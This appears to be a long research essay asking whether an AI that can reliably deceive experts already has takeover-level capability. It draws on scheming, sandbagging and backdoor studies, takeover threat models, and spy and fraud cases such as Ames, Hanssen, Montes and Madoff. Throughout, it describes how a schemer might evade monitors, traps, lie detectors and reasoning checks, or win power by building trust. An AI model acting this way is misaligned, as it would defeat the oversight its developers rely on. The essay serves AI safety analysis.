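Differences between systems have a similar effect. Suppose nine systems in ten have no flaw that the checks can detect, and the tenth lapses on 10% of checks. The average lapse rate is still 1%, but 90% of the systems pass every check. Failures would be common at first and then rare because the flawed systems had dropped out, but someone watching only the totals might think the systems were learning to hide.

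The same ambiguity has complicated research on how AI agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure in each minute of a task, which gives the same mathematics as independent checks. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that success curves cannot show such a fall, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of one task provide more information, but only if they are independent, and runs launched together may share infrastructure or come out nearly identical. Overseers therefore learn much less from repeating an old question than from finding a new one.

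### Concealment by behaving well

A schemer could do honest, useful work on all but a few occasions, whereas the arguments so far assume that it has something to cover up. While it works honestly, it needs no alibi or invented details, and separate copies agree because they are telling the truth. Training has already taught it how to behave well, so this requires no extra skill. It also has only a handful of occasions to give itself away, rather than thousands. If it commits three covert acts, each with a 10% chance of discovery, it has a 73% chance of staying hidden. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem, because a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

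This is a serious objection to premise 1, and one kind of model seems to support it. *AI Deception* describes models in which researchers have planted backdoors that lie dormant until a cue appears, such as a particular year. Such a model does not have to understand its overseers, and the backdoor is very hard to remove with current training methods.

But somebody chose that cue, whereas a schemer that nobody programmed has to decide for itself when to misbehave, so it again faces the problem of traps. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might avoid all misbehaviour until they are extremely confident of not being caught, and that roughly human-level models might find such confidence hard to reach while people are trying to trick them. A system that waits for this reason also forgoes what Carlsmith calls "early undermining", such as planting security holes or spoiling safety research, so its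 overseers benefit from its work in the meantime.

Overseers can also change what a system believes about its situation. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that teach them oversight does not work, so that a model which behaves well only under supervision will show how it behaves without it. To expose sandbagging, the researchers instead taught a model that evaluators would penalise high scores on dangerous tasks. The model then sandbagged on 96% of questions in a test presented as measuring dangerous capability, up from 43%. To withstand this, a schemer would have to question its own beliefs and work out which ones its overseers had planted, which is much harder than waiting quietly.

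Carlsmith discusses a gentler method, the "honest test", which gives a system a real reason to reveal its aims, for instance by letting it use a secure computing cluster however it likes. He expects this to work poorly on schemers, because overseers don't know what a schemer wants and so don't know what to offer it, and because a schemer may expect to gain more by waiting.

The remaining checks examine a system's reasoning and internal activity rather than its behaviour. A system waiting for its chance has to keep some track of whether the chance has come. A monitor can read this if the system does it in written reasoning, and tools that examine its internal activity might still find it if the system does it silently. *Position* recommends that developers watch the reasoning for signs that a model thinks it is in a test, and that they suppress that recognition during safety tests with activation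 steering, which alters the model's internal activity.

Neither tool is dependable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses the problem that a model can recognise a test without saying so, and *Position* cites experiments in which training models against a monitor that read their reasoning taught them to hide their intentions from the monitor. Carlsmith adds that a system might pass a lie detector because it sincerely believes it is aligned. To still be a schemer, it would need some internal process that keeps looking for opportunities and acts when one comes. A lie detector could miss that process even if other tools could find it.

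The objection therefore holds when overseers can see only a system's behaviour. In that case, a system that waits for its chance needs an aim that survives training, some idea that people are watching, and restraint. It needs more ability to wait undetected as overseers read more of its thinking and set better traps.

### One evaluation, months of use, a whole organisation

How plausible premise 1 is depends on how much concealment the word "reliably" covers.

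Passing a single evaluation deceptively does not require near-takeover-level capability. Ofria's simulated organisms did it without a plan, and a language model can often recognise a test from its format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. A single test also gives an AI few chances to contradict itself.

Staying hidden through months of use is harder, and how much harder depends on what the system does in that time. If it repeatedly sabotages work, it has to explain the failures, keep the explanations consistent across copies, and judge each attempt correctly in advance. The arithmetic then applies almost fully, and premise 1 is plausible. If it merely behaves well, the premise is plausible only where overseers have good traps or can read its reasoning or internal states. Without either safeguard, a well-behaved model of fairly ordinary ability might stay hidden for months.

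To hide from a whole organisation, a system must get past the teams that train it, evaluate it and monitor it in use. These teams use different methods, so their checks are less correlated than repetitions of one test. They also keep records, which they can re-examine when new tools arrive. Every copy of the system shares the same weights, so a lapse by one is evidence against all of them, and *n* is the total number of checks across all copies. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If each were an independent occasion for a lapse, a system would need *ac* to be below one in 1.8 million to have an even chance of going undetected through that many.

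Premise 1 is most plausible for this last grade. Even then, a dormant system could succeed with less capability, as long as no team has a tool that can detect its trigger.

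## Whether the same abilities are enough for takeover

Suppose premise 1 is right, and only a very capable system could hide its aims from a whole organisation for years. According to premise 2, such a system would have nearly everything it needs to take over. Whether that is true depends on what else a takeover requires and how hard those things are compared with concealment.

### What takeover needs besides deception

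Chapter 6 of Bostrom's book lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI gain control of the world. The first two columns below follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. The last column compares each superpower with what skilled concealment requires.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Does skilled concealment need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Yes |
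| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support | Partly, to mislead people but not to recruit them |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Only to tamper with logs or monitors |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance | No |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | No |
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter | No |

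Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system also needs strategy and social skill to stay hidden, but only enough to deceive one set of overseers.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, produced a shorter list in 2025 after studying how an AI could kill every human with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or heat-trapping gases. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, gives four requirements. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, win people's help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without people. It would fail if it lacked any of these. The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people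 would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the researchers thought the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI could reach the survivors, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

But causing extinction requires more than takeover does. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI with control over humanity would be in no hurry, and could later order some people to kill the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI without good robots might gain such power by paying individuals and companies to do things for it, covertly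 influencing leaders, or hacking critical infrastructure. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that an AI would use human computers, factories and DNA laboratories until it had built its own. RAND's list therefore probably overstates what takeover requires.

But ruling through people is also difficult. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss an AI civilisation that relies on unskilled people who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if robots did nearly everything else. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks it would take tens of millions, because somebody has to be at each mine, crawl space and telephone pole when a robot gets stuck. If Lee is right, an AI with poor robots would need to keep tens of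 millions of workers obedient.

People can take back wealth that an AI gains openly. In the reading group's discussion, one participant worried about a trading program that ended up with trillions of dollars, and another answered that the world would sooner close its stock markets for good. An AI may therefore have to conceal what it is doing to keep money and the other ingredients of takeover.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives deception a much larger share. Four of the seven capabilities it lists as relevant to loss of control (deception, theory of mind, situational awareness and oversight evasion) are also needed for concealment. The other three are persuasion, autonomous replication and the capacity to plan and act independently. The list is not exhaustive, however, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also included offensive cyber capabilities. Both editions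 treat access to things like power grids as part of the system's environment, so their lists of capabilities hardly cover the physical side of takeover. Both also acknowledge that nobody knows which combination of capabilities would be enough.

### T as the highest of several thresholds

If a takeover requires deception and every other ingredient, a system can take over only when it has acquired the hardest one. The takeover threshold is then the highest of the ingredient thresholds:

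*T* = max(*D*, *h*, *t*, *r*, *p*, *s*),

where *h* stands for hacking, *t* for technology, *r* for resources, *p* for physical reach and *s* for survival without human upkeep (if takeover requires that at all). Because D is one of the numbers on the list, it cannot exceed T. The gap is empty only if deception comes last, or ties for last.

In an invented example on a single scale of capability, deception becomes reliable at level 6, hacking at 5 and physical logistics at 9. T is then 9, and the gap between deception and T is 3 levels. A system at level 7 can deceive its overseers and break into computer networks, but it cannot keep power stations fuelled or machines repaired. If logistics became easier and its threshold fell to 6, T would also fall to 6 and the gap would disappear. Making hacking easier instead would leave T at 9, because logistics would still require level 9.

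This logic counts against the strong form of the claim. The gap is empty only if deception is at least as hard as every other ingredient, and a single much harder ingredient is enough to make it wide. Someone who had no idea how the six ingredients in the formula ranked would give deception a one-in-six chance of being the hardest. There is reason to put the chance higher, because deception has to succeed at every repeated check, while stealing a model's weights has to work only once.

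The formula is too rigid in one respect, because ingredients can partly replace each other. A system with money could hire drivers instead of operating lorries itself, which might lower its logistics threshold from 9 to 7. A persuasive system could ask someone for a password it couldn't steal. T therefore depends on the least demanding combination of ingredients that would work, and skill at deception can lower the level required for some of the others.

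### Takeover without deception

All of this assumes that takeover requires deception. If there are several routes to takeover, T is the level at which the easiest one becomes possible, and some routes may not require skilled concealment. In the example, suppose that AI systems already fly a country's military drones and run its power grid. An open attack might then require only hacking, at level 5. T would be 5, one level below D, and a system could take over even though it could not have fooled experts for long.

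*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's national security advisers during a massive cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many participants thought that current response capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. The scenario assumed that the agents had spread, so the exercise is not evidence that an AI could do this.

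The exercise does illustrate how little concealment an open attack might need. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and the agents benefited from that confusion for a week. Hiding responsibility for an attack for a week is much easier than hiding an aim from auditors for a year.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. On the estimates he uses, the computing power that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together, and they need a place to operate where they can't be shut down. They might use a company's own servers while appearing to do its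 work, or recruit people to rent property for them. Once they could defend such a place, governments might realise that the AIs wanted autonomy and still hesitate to attack, as they would with many small countries today. The AIs would therefore need good concealment at first, but much less once they could defend themselves.

People might also hand over control without a fight. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi discusses a future in which states and companies no longer need human workers, so people lose both their jobs and their leverage. Solving the technical problems of alignment would not prevent this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple's view that an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people, could be one to five years away, and extinction 10 to 20 years away.

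It isn't obvious that this route lies below D for a misaligned system, though. People who knew a system was misaligned would presumably not put it in charge of an army. But people might still put a misaligned system in charge if they hadn't checked it carefully, or if they feared that a rival would otherwise get ahead. They might also do so in good faith if the system's aims diverged from theirs only once it had power, as in Bostrom's story of the AI that wants to please its sponsor.

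### The case for one general ability

The best argument for premise 2 is that deceiving people, breaking into computers and running a supply chain are all applications of a general ability to plan and solve problems. If so, a system with enough of that ability to do one will soon manage the others.

Bostrom makes a version of this argument. He distinguishes what a superintelligence can do immediately, its "direct reach", from what it can do after building the tools or skills it lacks, its "indirect reach". *Superintelligence 5* summarises him as saying that different kinds of superintelligence have different direct reach but the same indirect reach, because each could ultimately produce the others. *Superintelligence* describes a system that can develop "new cognitive modules and skills as needed", including empathy and political acumen. For example, a system that was good at AI research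 might use that skill to give itself social skills.

Hacking could supply other ingredients more directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that North Korea has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that a rogue AI could do the same, or could hack humanoid robots to gain a physical foothold. (North Korea has not come close to taking over the world, so money and hackers only go so far.)

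The AI researcher Nate Soares ties deception itself to general problem-solving, in an argument about what he calls "deep deceptiveness". He imagines an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it so hard against deception that its mind cuts off any thought of misleading the operators. It then gets stuck on a practical problem:

1. The AI notices that long sets of instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because operators stop to read the instructions, but the AI cannot think about that, since such thoughts come too close to deception.
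2. A process that looks after stalled work treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle. It translates the problem into an abstract network, in which the operators are merely points with different tendencies to check things carefully.
3. It searches the network for a way through, as it would in a strategy game, and finds one: wait for a particular weekday, and send a dozen or so much smaller requests first.

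The AI has evaded review without having any thought that its training taught it to avoid. Each step is a useful way to solve problems, and training the AI not to combine such steps would severely impair its problem-solving. Soares calls the story fanciful, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the details. If deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goals, a good enough problem-solver will tend to discover that.

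This supports the idea that deception and other abilities have a common source more than the idea that they appear at the same level of capability. The AI in the story gets one batch of instructions past some busy operators, and it has no cover story to maintain. If deception comes so naturally from ordinary problem-solving, it may appear long before a system can operate a semiconductor industry. Anyone who uses the story to argue for premise 2 has to explain why the same general ability would not produce D well before T.

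A little algebra makes the limits of the argument clearer. Suppose that each ingredient's threshold is a shared level of general ability, *G*, plus an offset of its own, *e*, for whatever makes that ingredient unusually hard or easy. If takeover needs every ingredient, then

*T* − *D* = (*G* + largest *e*) − (*G* + deception's *e*) = largest *e* − deception's *e*.

The level of general ability that all the skills share cancels out when they are compared. A strong general ability narrows the gap between skills only by keeping each one close to that shared level, and it gives no reason to think that deception has the largest offset from it. It therefore supports the weak form of the claim but not the strong form.

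The strong form can still be defended by treating general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* takes this view and predicts that developers would probably miss when a model acquired it and scale the model straight past human level to superintelligence. A system that made such a jump could pass D and T together. That prediction depends on how large the jumps between models are as well as on what general intelligence is, and a smaller jump could still leave a model between the two thresholds.

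Another argument for premise 2 is that a hidden system could use its time to gain what it lacks. *AI Deception* warns that concealment would let a system gather resources, fine-tune itself or copy itself unnoticed, and that the copies would spread the deception further. If a hidden system could reliably acquire everything it still needed for a takeover, it would already have takeover-level capability, however weak it looked. This argument is better than the appeal to general ability because it applies specifically to systems that can hide.

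But a system that gathers resources by buying servers or moving money creates records inside and outside the company, and each record could expose it. A dormant system that started doing this would lose the advantage of waiting, and it would have to hide from banks and governments as well as evaluators.

### Uneven abilities

The gaps between an AI's abilities may be large. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. She describes a 2025 test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that some of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. If AI abilities are that uneven, a system could be very good at deceiving people and still be very bad at managing a warehouse.

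*There is no IQ for AI* rejects the idea of a single scale on which AI progresses past recognisable thresholds. A commenter on the post replied that researchers kept finding new abilities together as models grew, and that GPT-4 improved at many tasks at once, which is what a general factor would produce. Both observations can be true, because abilities can improve together from one generation of models to the next and still be at very different levels within each generation.

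The usual reply to the point about uneven abilities is that a sufficiently general system would fix its own weaknesses. For example, Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she expects that once AI takes over AI research, the resulting systems could learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. The main work left would then be to build enough machines and put AI in charge of them.

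Lee doubts that the physical skills would follow so easily. Human hands combine precise movement with many touch sensors, and they heal. Robots that need a new elbow motor every week would cost too much to use. He also points to tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this know-how because doing so is profitable, and that a more general system could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. She thinks poor "brains" hold today's robots back more than poor bodies do.

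Lee and Cotra's disagreement matters for the gap between deception and takeover because a misaligned system can't easily practise physical work in secret. It might improve its hacking inside a computer, but it would need a chip factory to learn to run one, and its early failures would be expensive and conspicuous. If Lee is right, AI systems will be capable of skilled deception long before they can do the physical work a takeover requires. If Cotra is right, companies will openly develop the missing skills for commercial reasons, and a hidden misaligned system would only have to wait for them to do so.

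Great intelligence might not bring equally great power. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis challenges Bostrom's claim that a small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance, pointing out that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

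### How both thresholds move

Both thresholds depend on people's precautions, so the gap between them can close even if the models stay the same. Better oversight raises the deception threshold (D), and it also raises the takeover threshold (T) if deception is, or becomes, the hardest part of takeover. This fits the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s observation that the minimum capability needed to undermine human control rises as safeguards improve.

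Wider use of AI lowers T. The 2026 edition of the report lists three relevant features of an AI system's surroundings: how critical the systems it interacts with are, the channels it can act through, and its permissions. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. Cotra expects that countries will eventually depend entirely on automated militaries, and that AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

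The invented example shows how such changes affect a model that stays at level 7. In the example, a takeover has to be covert except where noted.

| Situation | D | Hardest other ingredient | T | Gap | What the level-7 model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 9 | 9 | 3 | Hide, but not take over |
| Robots come into wide use | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Hide and take over |
| Oversight improves | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Neither |
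| Both changes | 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 | Neither, unless an open attack would work |

The gap closes in every row after the first, but the model becomes far more dangerous in one of those rows and easier to catch in another. So knowing that the gap has closed is of little use without knowing which threshold moved.

Companies may find it hard to raise D without giving up the benefits of AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people who want to use AI for important work can either check everything it does, which slows them down, or rely on it and give it the power to take over. A company that chose speed would lower both thresholds, D by checking less and T by delegating more. If D fell from 6 to 4 and T from 9 to 7, the gap would still be 3 levels. But a level-5 model that overseers used to catch could now hide from them, and a level-7 model could now take over.

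## Why fooling evaluators may be easier than defeating institutions

The main counterargument to the claim that skilled deception requires near-takeover-level capability is that evaluators are a far weaker opponent than institutions. An AI that hides its aims has to get past the people who test and monitor it, most of whom work for one company, whereas a takeover would mean overcoming everyone who tried to stop it, including armies, governments, banks and the engineers who run power stations. If this is right, an AI could learn to deceive experts reliably long before it could take over, even if deception is as hard as premise 1 states.

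### The two opponents compared

| | Evaluators | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Dozens or hundreds, mostly at one company | Millions, in many countries |
| Time available | Weeks before a release, then whatever attention monitoring gets | Years, for as long as anyone keeps resisting |
| Procedure | Partly published and often repeated | Largely improvised once people see the attack |
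| What the AI has to do | Leave no convincing evidence | Win against people who are also trying to win |
| Regrouping | Possible, but only after someone suspects a problem | Possible after almost any defeat that leaves people free to act |
| Force and infrastructure | Control of the model's servers and training | Control of armies, police, power grids and communications |

Fooling evaluators may be easier than defeating institutions mainly because evaluators who see nothing wrong have little reason to look harder, while institutions under attack respond. An AI that spoils a safety experiment has to make one failure look ordinary to a few researchers who already expect some experiments to fail. If it seizes a country's power grid instead, it has to keep the grid running while engineers cut cables, soldiers retake substations and neighbouring countries disconnect their lines. It can't rehearse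 for all of this, because its opponents will choose their responses only after they see what it has done.

An AI that takes over has to keep succeeding, as a hidden AI does, because power that people could soon take back doesn't count as takeover. If people make 20 independent attempts to regain control in a year, and each has a 5% chance of working, the AI has about a 36% chance of lasting the year. This counts against one possible defense of the claim, that a hidden AI has to succeed at every check while a takeover has to succeed only once.

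However, the table slightly understates evaluators' power. They can switch a model off the same day they catch it, which no government could do to a model that had copied itself onto computers abroad. Institutions can also be slow and divided, like the players in RAND's cyberattack exercise when they did not know whom to blame.

### People who fooled experts for years

Some spies and fraudsters have fooled experts for years, even though their abilities were within the normal human range and none of them came close to being able to seize a country. This is evidence against the counterargument that such deception requires nearly as much ability as a takeover.

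Robert Hanssen lasted longest, but his case is the weakest evidence because the FBI scrutinized him so little. An FBI agent, he began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979 and was still spying for Moscow when the FBI arrested him in February 2001, though he spied for only about nine of those years, in three periods. In his 25-year career, the FBI never gave him a polygraph test, never asked him for a financial disclosure form, and reinvestigated his background once. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) that he escaped detection because of bad security, not great cunning. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, and put much of the cash it paid him into a savings account in his own name, a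 block from FBI headquarters. He also searched the FBI's computer system for his own name. The system could record such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless someone had already alleged wrongdoing. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer before it received information in late 2000 that identified Hanssen.

Bernard Madoff faced many more checks, but they were shallow. He ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received six substantive complaints about him between June 1992 and December 2008. It carried out three examinations and two investigations, and the fraud ended only when Madoff confessed. The SEC's inspector general, Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told senators that in all that time nobody had verified Madoff's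 trades with an independent third party:

- In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, an outside body that could have shown whether he was trading, but they got the records from Madoff.
- Later examiners drafted a letter asking a securities dealers' association for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In a parallel examination, a financial institution replied that it had seen no activity in Madoff's account for the period in question. The official who received this reply did not follow it up.

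Madoff later said he had thought it was "game over" after he testified in May 2006 about how he cleared his trades, Insurance Journal (2009) reported. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that inappropriate ties to Madoff had influenced the examinations. The SEC staff were experts mainly in the sense that their job was to check people like Madoff. They were often inexperienced, and Inspector General David Kotz said they lacked the skills to match him, according to The Washington Times (2009).

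Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests given by CIA specialists while he was selling the names of American agents to the KGB and its successor, which he did from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. He came close to failing both, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). In 1986, he kept reacting when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he was about to leave for Rome and worried that the Soviets might approach him there. The examiner went through the questions again and passed him. In 1991, he reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner asked him to come back, and a different examiner passed him four days later. The KGB had advised him to relax but had not trained him to beat the test.

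A second chance makes a test much easier to beat. Suppose a guilty person reacts suspiciously in 70% of sittings. Then 30% of guilty people pass if the test is a single sitting, but 51% pass if a clean second sitting can cancel a bad first one.

Ames was careless about money too. He spent at least $1.4 million during those years on take-home pay of about $336,000, and he bought a $540,000 house with cash. A colleague reported his new wealth in November 1989. The investigator looked into it, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads. It took the CIA until 1992 to get the bank records that exposed Ames.

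Of the four, Ana Montes comes closest to skilled concealment. She spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that she knew when she applied in 1985 that the DIA, unlike the CIA, did not polygraph applicants. She assumed that the agency could trace what its employees looked up, so she searched only for material that her job could explain. She passed two full reinvestigations, in 1991 and in 1996–97, and beat a polygraph. In November 1996, after a colleague reported her, an agent questioned her and was satisfied with her answers. In 1991, she had to admit that she had misreported part of her past when she applied. The reviewers noted a tendency to "twist the truth" but renewed her access.

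Montes was caught through evidence she could not control. The FBI knew from secret intelligence that a spy inside the DIA had visited the American base at Guantánamo Bay at a particular time and had bought a certain model of computer in Virginia in 1996. According to CNN (2016), an investigator named Carmichael, who had once had to drop his suspicions about Montes, found her name on a list of visitors to the base. An FBI agent then found the shop's record of the computer sale.

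Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Madoff got past evaluators for years, and interviews and polygraph tests did not expose any of them. But they could not avoid conviction and prison once investigators had identified them as suspects or, in Madoff's case, once he had confessed. The FBI arrested Hanssen after investigating him for three months. He and Ames received life sentences, Montes got 25 years and Madoff got 150.

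### Luck, skill and the missing cases

These four people are famous because they kept up their deceptions for so long, and investigators know about them because they eventually failed. The record omits deceivers who were never caught, which makes concealment look harder than it is, but it also omits many who failed early, which has the opposite effect.

Screening stops some people before they begin. The CIA's medical office told a security commission in 1994 that polygraph tests let it screen out 50% to 75% of its most troubled applicants, although most of those people were presumably not spies. The Defense Department's inspectors also name four spies who would not have applied for a job requiring a polygraph test, because they feared exposure. Even successful screening can backfire. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test, and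 he took revenge by giving secrets to the KGB. Investigators then blamed him for some losses that Ames had caused.

Suppose 1,000 people try to deceive a security service, and each has a 1% chance of going undetected for ten years. About ten will succeed, and books about spies will mostly be about them. But none of the ten has skilled concealment, which requires a high chance of success. The human cases therefore show that people can fool experts for years without anything like takeover-level capability, but not that any of these people could have done it reliably.

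D depends on the checking that overseers actually do, and the Hanssen, Madoff and Montes cases suggest that this often falls well short of what they could do. A defender of the claim could reply that these overseers neglected obvious checks, so their failures tell us little about experts who use every tool they have. That reply is fair for Hanssen and Madoff but weaker for Montes, whose agency investigated her several times and cleared her. AI companies may neglect checks too, because they have deadlines, rival teams and projects they want to succeed.

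### How an AI's position differs

An AI model is far more exposed than a spy in some ways. The CIA gave Ames two polygraph tests in almost nine years. Developers can ask a model the equivalent question thousands of times, with a different pretext each time. Ames said that passing in 1986 gave him confidence later, but developers can erase a model's memory between tests so that it doesn't know it has passed before. They can also read the model's written reasoning and inspect its internal activity, which should be more informative than a polygraph chart.

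Reruns are powerful because they let overseers measure how often someone reacts suspiciously. Suppose an honest person does so in 10% of sittings, compared with 70% for the guilty person in the earlier example. Requiring ten clean sittings in a row would catch almost every guilty person but would also fail about 65% of honest ones. With 1,000 sittings, overseers could easily tell a 10% rate from a 70% rate. Reruns do little against a model that behaves perfectly in every test.

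Developers can also retrain a model they distrust. The CIA could move Ames to another office, as it did several times, but it could not change what he wanted. Retraining might remove a bad goal, or it might only teach the model to hide it better.

All these powers raise D, but most raise T much less, because a model that has escaped or seized its own servers no longer has to take tests. The human cases therefore probably make the gap look wider than it would be for an AI under careful oversight.

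But a model may have read about its overseers' methods in its training data, whereas the spies had to seek out this information. Montes used a privacy law to request her own security file, then photographed the investigators' reports for the Cubans. Hanssen found documents about the hunt for him on the FBI's computer system.

A model also lacks many of the weaknesses that gave the spies away or nearly did. It never gets tired or drunk. Ames, a heavy drinker, once went to Zurich when his KGB meeting was in Vienna, and he let his boss play games on a laptop full of classified files. A model also has no need for conspicuous purchases like Ames's Jaguar, and it has no family to become suspicious. Hanssen's wife caught him reading a message from his handlers in 1981, and his brother-in-law reported suspicious cash in 1990.

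A model scheming alone also has no foreign partner whose secrets might leak, but it would have to create its own diversions. The KGB did this for Ames. It spent years planting false explanations for the loss of the agents he had betrayed, and it used some who were already under arrest to suggest that they were safe.

A deceptive AI's closest substitute for a partner is other copies of itself. If a company uses copies of a model to check one another's work, the checkers may be part of the deception. The CIA was in a similar position with Aldrich Ames, whose job in 1985, the year he began spying for the Soviet Union, included checking its Soviet operations for security problems.

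Which side gains more depends largely on whether the overseers use their advantages. A company that stores all its models' reasoning but reads it only after a complaint would repeat the FBI's mistake with Hanssen's computer searches.

### When people hand over the power

Defenders of the claim have a good reply to the whole comparison. An AI that keeps its overseers' trust may never have to defeat an institution, because people may hand it the power it needs. This could happen in stages:

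1. The AI passes its checks and does useful work, so people come to rely on it.
2. They give it more access, perhaps to a company's code at first and later to its security systems, or to a country's power grid and weapons.
3. Eventually, its access covers the means of stopping it, such as the servers it runs on and the systems that monitor it.
4. It drops the pretence, and nobody can take the power back.

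Each grant of access lowers T. In the earlier invented example, D was 6 and T was 9. If every year of good behaviour earns a level-6 model enough access to lower T by one level, it can take over after three years without improving.

The human cases support the early stages. After Montes passed her 1996–97 reinvestigation, the DIA gave her access to more secret programmes. She also won one of the highest awards in American intelligence for her work on Cuba. Ames sat on a promotion panel, where he saw the personnel records of every CIA operations officer at one grade. Madoff's reputation protected him. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby said SEC staff had deferred more to Madoff than to the people who reported him.

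People also put too much trust in passed tests. CIA investigators grew less suspicious of Ames after his 1991 polygraph test and paused their inquiry that autumn. Suppose they had thought there was a 20% chance that he was a spy, and that 51% of spies and all honest officers passed the test. His pass should have lowered that chance only to about 11%. Overseers of a model near D should learn even less from its clean record, but they might still give the model more responsibility.

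None of the four people reached the third stage. Montes could read secret files but could not stop the FBI from arresting her. Madoff controlled billions of dollars, but the money did not keep him out of prison. Other people still controlled the police, the courts and access to the buildings. Those who trusted the four could still withdraw that trust, though doing so can be difficult. The head of the CIA's Soviet division forced Ames out in 1990, but by September 1991 Ames had persuaded the same man to take him back.

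The reply does show that an AI's strength in an open fight is a poor measure of T. People could close the gap by giving a hidden AI more and more control. This danger may be greater with AI than with any spy, because a model that fooled one set of evaluators might win one company's approval and then have copies put to work in thousands of organisations at once. A human deceiver would have to win access to each organisation separately.

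However, this reply doesn't support premise 2, which is about the abilities an AI already has when it can deceive experts. According to the reply, such an AI could gain the power to take over later because people will trust it. Until then, it can deceive experts but can't take over, so the reply depends on a gap between the two abilities. At most, it is a reason to think that the gap might close quickly.

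How quickly the gap closes would depend on what control people refuse to hand over to AI models. For example, a company could rule that no copy of a model may administer the servers it runs on, and could give the power to shut those servers down to people who don't rely on the model's advice. The model would then have to talk those people out of the rule, which gives them another chance to become suspicious, or overpower them, which successful deception would have let it avoid.

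## Safety cases that rest on a model's inability to scheme

Before a company gives an AI model more control, it needs some reason to think the model won't abuse it. One reason could be that the model is too bad at deceiving people to do serious harm, whatever its aims. Developers can make this argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The most precise attempt to connect deception with harm is a safety case from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It depends on how well the model can reason about oversight and act without overseers noticing, an ability called stealth.

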